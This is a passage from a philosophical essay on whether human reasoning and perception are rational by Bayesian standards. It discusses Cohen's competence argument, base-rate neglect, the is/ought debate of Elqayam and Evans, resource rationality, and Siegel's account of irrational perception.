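*Reason and Rationality* sets out the pessimistic reading of Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, on which ordinary people lack the competence to handle many reasoning tasks and rely on simple rules of thumb instead. The term "competence" comes from linguistics. People who know their language's grammar still stumble over sentences when tired, and linguists attribute such slips to performance. On the pessimistic view, a wrong answer to the cab problem reflects a lack of competence rather than a slip, because most people don't have the right rule to begin with.

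The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?* (1981) that no experiment could show that people are irrational. He thought that rules of good reasoning get their authority from ordinary people's intuitions about particular inferences, organized into a consistent system. A psychologist describing people's competence at reasoning would have to start from the same intuitions, so the description and the standard must agree. On this view, if people give an answer that seems wrong, either they made a slip or lacked some special training, or the experimenter applied the wrong standard.

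Cohen thought experimenters often applied the wrong standard to base rates. Suppose a patient has one of two diseases, A or B, and A is 19 times as common. A test that is right 80% of the time for either disease indicates B. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that she has A is still 19/23, or about 83%. Cohen would choose the treatment for B, because a patient cares about her own case and not the long run.

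This advice is hard to accept. Of 1,000 such patients, 950 have A and 50 have B, and the test result is B for 190 of the first group and 40 of the second. If all 230 took the treatment for B, 190 of them would get the wrong one. A patient who knows nothing that sets her apart from the other 229 has no reason to think she is one of the 40 who have B.

Cohen's general argument also has a problem, because people can accept a bad rule even after thinking about it. Some gamblers believe, even on reflection, that black is due after a long run of red. If considered intuitions were enough to justify a rule, theirs would justify the gambler's fallacy. Cohen's defenders could appeal to experts' intuitions instead, but then ordinary people's competence might differ from the standard, and an experiment could reveal the difference.

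The distinction between competence and performance is still useful. If an error is only a slip in performance, it should mostly disappear when people pay attention, have a reason to be accurate or get enough practice. Base-rate neglect often survives all of these, including 200 rounds of feedback. But many people who fail with percentages succeed with natural frequencies, so they have some ability to use base rates. That ability seems to depend heavily on how the problem is presented, a more modest conclusion than either Cohen's or the pessimists'.

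### What people say and what they infer

Rescorla has a different objection to the pessimistic reading. Many of the famous errors are in explicit judgements of probability, and people can be bad at those and still carry out Bayesian inference. A student who fails a course in symbolic logic may still make valid deductions every day. Likewise, people who get the Linda problem wrong may have credences that they never put into words, and update them well.

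This is a good reason not to draw conclusions about the visual system from the Linda problem. Hahn (2026), in *Human Rationality in Research*, also doubts that the perceptual system and a person working through a written scenario use much the same process, even if Bayes' rule applies to both.

Distinguishing explicit judgements from perception is only a limited defence of human rationality. Explicit judgements matter in their own right, as when a doctor tells a patient what a positive test means. Some of the errors also occur when nobody asks for a probability. For example, most students who played for real money bet on the longer sequence of dice rolls. The distinction also means that near-optimal use of sight and touch doesn't show that people reason well about Linda, just as mistakes about Linda don't show that perception is un-Bayesian. Researchers who think people have coherent credences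 beneath their incoherent answers need evidence for those credences, such as choices in other tasks.

Some mismatches between people and a Bayesian model aren't errors. According to *The Bayesian boom*, a model sets a standard for how people should reason only to the extent that their task is one of inference. In a study by Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn, people used reports from unreliable witnesses to judge where a body was likely to be. This was clearly a problem of inference, and the task supplied the priors, so it makes sense to call a departure from Bayes' rule a mistake.

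It makes less sense for Anderson's Bayesian model of how people sort objects into categories. In this model, the purpose of categories is to predict features that people haven't yet seen, and after n objects the prior probability that the next one belongs to a new category is:

(1 − c) / ((1 − c) + c × n)

In John Anderson's rational model of categorization, the prior probability that the next object belongs to a new category depends on c, the probability that any two objects share a category. After five objects, the prior is about 0.32 if c is 0.3 and 0.08 if c is 0.7. Rationality doesn't require people to use either value, or to sort objects in order to make predictions. When Emmanuel Pothos and colleagues found that other models matched people's sorting better, nobody concluded that people were sorting irrationally.

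### From "is" to "ought"

Elqayam and Evans (2011), in *Subtracting "ought" from "is"*, recommend that psychologists studying higher mental processes stop judging people's reasoning altogether. They accept the use of logic or probability theory to describe how people think, but object to the claim that people ought to think that way, partly because researchers often disagree about which theory should be the standard. For example, in Wason's card task, turning over A and 2 is a mistake by the standard of classical logic but can be a good choice by the standard of expected information.

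Elqayam and Evans think that psychologists are tempted to settle such disputes with data, which can't settle them. They reconstruct Oaksford and Chater's case for Bayesian norms roughly as follows:

1. People behave in a way that approximates Bayesian probability.
2. This behaviour is successful.
3. Therefore, Bayesian probability is the right standard for reasoning.

The argument moves from premises about what people do to a conclusion about what they should do. Philosophers have debated this kind of step since David Hume identified it in the eighteenth century. Elqayam and Evans compare it to arguing that we shouldn't fly because people naturally fear heights. Another premise, such as "people ought to reason in whatever way succeeds", could fill the gap, but no experiment on reasoning can establish it.

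A defender of rational analysis can reply that it aims to explain how people do reason, and never infers from this how they ought to reason. This describes the method fairly, but Oaksford and Chater have claimed more for it. Elqayam and Evans quote them as saying that the computational level "must be normatively justified".

A deeper reply is that psychologists need norms even to describe reasoning. *Just the facts, and only the facts, about human rationality?* (2011) argues that reasoning is a competence, and that the concept of competence is itself normative. Marr's example of a cash register makes this plausible. If someone enters 3 and 5 and the display shows 7, we can record that without any norm, but to call it a fault we have to know that the machine is supposed to add. Similarly, a psychologist can't say that someone has misjudged a distance or failed to remember a word without some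 idea of what the person or system was supposed to do.

Elqayam and Evans can accept much of this, because they distinguish several meanings of "ought". "You must take the second exit" tells a driver how to reach her destination, while "poverty should not exist" expresses a value. A heart ought to pump blood only in something like the first sense, and stating the problem that a mind solves seems to require only that sense too. A Bayesian model can therefore show that a way of thinking is a good means to a goal in a certain environment. To show that people's credences ought to obey the axioms whatever their goals, we would need the arguments about bets and accuracy, which evidence about how people think can't replace.

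Describing how people reason without evaluating it would also leave out questions that matter outside the laboratory. Linguists can describe double negatives in African American Vernacular English, such as "I don't know nothing", without treating them as errors, and Elqayam and Evans want psychologists to treat reasoning the same way. But a dialect with double negatives works well for its speakers, while a doctor who tells John he is 95% likely to be ill may lead him to accept a dangerous treatment. We have good reason to call the doctor's answer wrong and look for ways to improve it.

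### A standard for limited minds

Exact Bayesian inference may seem an unfair standard if it is impossible. Levy reports that Lieder and Griffiths suggested in 2020 that resource rationality, the best use of limited time and computation, is "a more realistic normative standard". By this standard, a person who used a good shortcut would be rational even if it sometimes led to a fallacy.

Levy objects that resource rationality changes the question. Bayesian epistemology is about what to believe given the evidence, while resource rationality is about how to use limited means to reach one's goals. Anchoring shows how the two differ, since the best time to stop adjusting an estimate depends on how much errors matter. Two people with the same prior and the same evidence could both be resource-rational yet give different estimates because one cared more about being right. It is sensible for that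 person to think longer, but the evidence doesn't support a different answer for each of them.

People can use both a strict standard and a more forgiving one. A chess player with ten seconds left might make a move that loses to a long sequence she had no time to foresee. Her move was a mistake, but she may have used her ten seconds very well. Levy accepts that the more forgiving standard may suit everyday thinking, and insists only that it shouldn't replace the strict one, which science in particular still needs.

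However, one part of resource rationality is about belief alone. If seven of someone's ten simulations show a tower falling, and every probability was equally likely beforehand, the Bayesian sampler's adjustment for small samples lowers her estimate from 0.7 to 0.67. This adjustment reduces the average squared error from about 0.017 to 0.014. She doesn't need a practical goal to prefer the more accurate estimate. Her goals matter only in deciding whether ten samples were enough, and Levy's objection applies to that decision.

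The same adjustment can produce the conjunction fallacy. Each of her answers may then be a sensible use of a small sample, even though together they are incoherent. It seems reasonable to criticize the set of answers without criticizing how she reached each one.

A good fit can't show that people balance effort and accuracy well, however, if researchers chose the cost of thinking to produce that fit.

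### Can a perception be irrational?

Many of the best-fitting Bayesian models are of perception, and it is unclear whether seeing can be rational or irrational. Rescorla emphasizes that the perceptual system carries out these inferences, not the perceiver. A person who sees a shaded disc as a bump hasn't weighed any evidence. She will still see the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion as unequal after measuring them, and it would be odd to call her unreasonable for that. Levy notes that researchers usually describe perception as optimal rather than rational.

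The philosopher Susanna Siegel takes the opposite view in *The Rationality of Perception* (2017). Her best-known example is Jill, who fears that Jack is angry with her. When Jill sees him, her fear makes his face look angry, and she takes this as evidence that he is. Suppose her credence in his anger was 0.5, and his actual expression was equally likely whether he was angry or calm. Seeing his face should leave her credence at 0.5. But if she treats an angry look as four times as likely from an angry man as from a calm one, her credence rises to 0.8. Her fear has supported itself, much as the students' opinions about capital punishment did.

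Siegel concludes that Jill's experience is itself irrational, and so gives her less reason to believe that Jack is angry than a normal experience would. Others would say that her experience is only a misfortune, as if she had seen him in a distorting mirror. She doesn't know that her fear has affected how he looks to her, so she may be reasonable to believe what she sees.

Jill can't control how Jack looks to her, but that doesn't refute Siegel, since people can't simply choose their beliefs either. A more important difference between beliefs and perceptions is that beliefs can respond to reasons. If a friend tells Jill that fear is affecting how she sees Jack, she can stop trusting his angry look even if he still looks angry to her. It would then be fair to criticize her conclusion but not her perception.

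Bayesian models make Siegel's view harder to apply, because in them a prior influences every percept. A disc looks like a bump partly because the visual system expects light from above, and nobody thinks this experience is irrational. The difference may be where the expectation comes from. People revise their assumption about light when touch contradicts it, whereas Jill's fear may have no basis in how Jack has behaved. But if a prior is inborn, the perceiver never had any evidence for it, so it seems better to ask only whether it is accurate.

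Hahn asks whether it makes sense to apply decision theory to slime mould, which has no brain but still makes something like decisions when it forages. As with the pea plants, we can compare its behaviour with the best possible behaviour without supposing that it has reasons for what it does. We can do the same for a visual system, and ask about rationality only when a person decides whether to believe what she sees. Someone who feels that one object is heavier than a group that includes it makes a mistake in reasoning only if she goes on to believe it.
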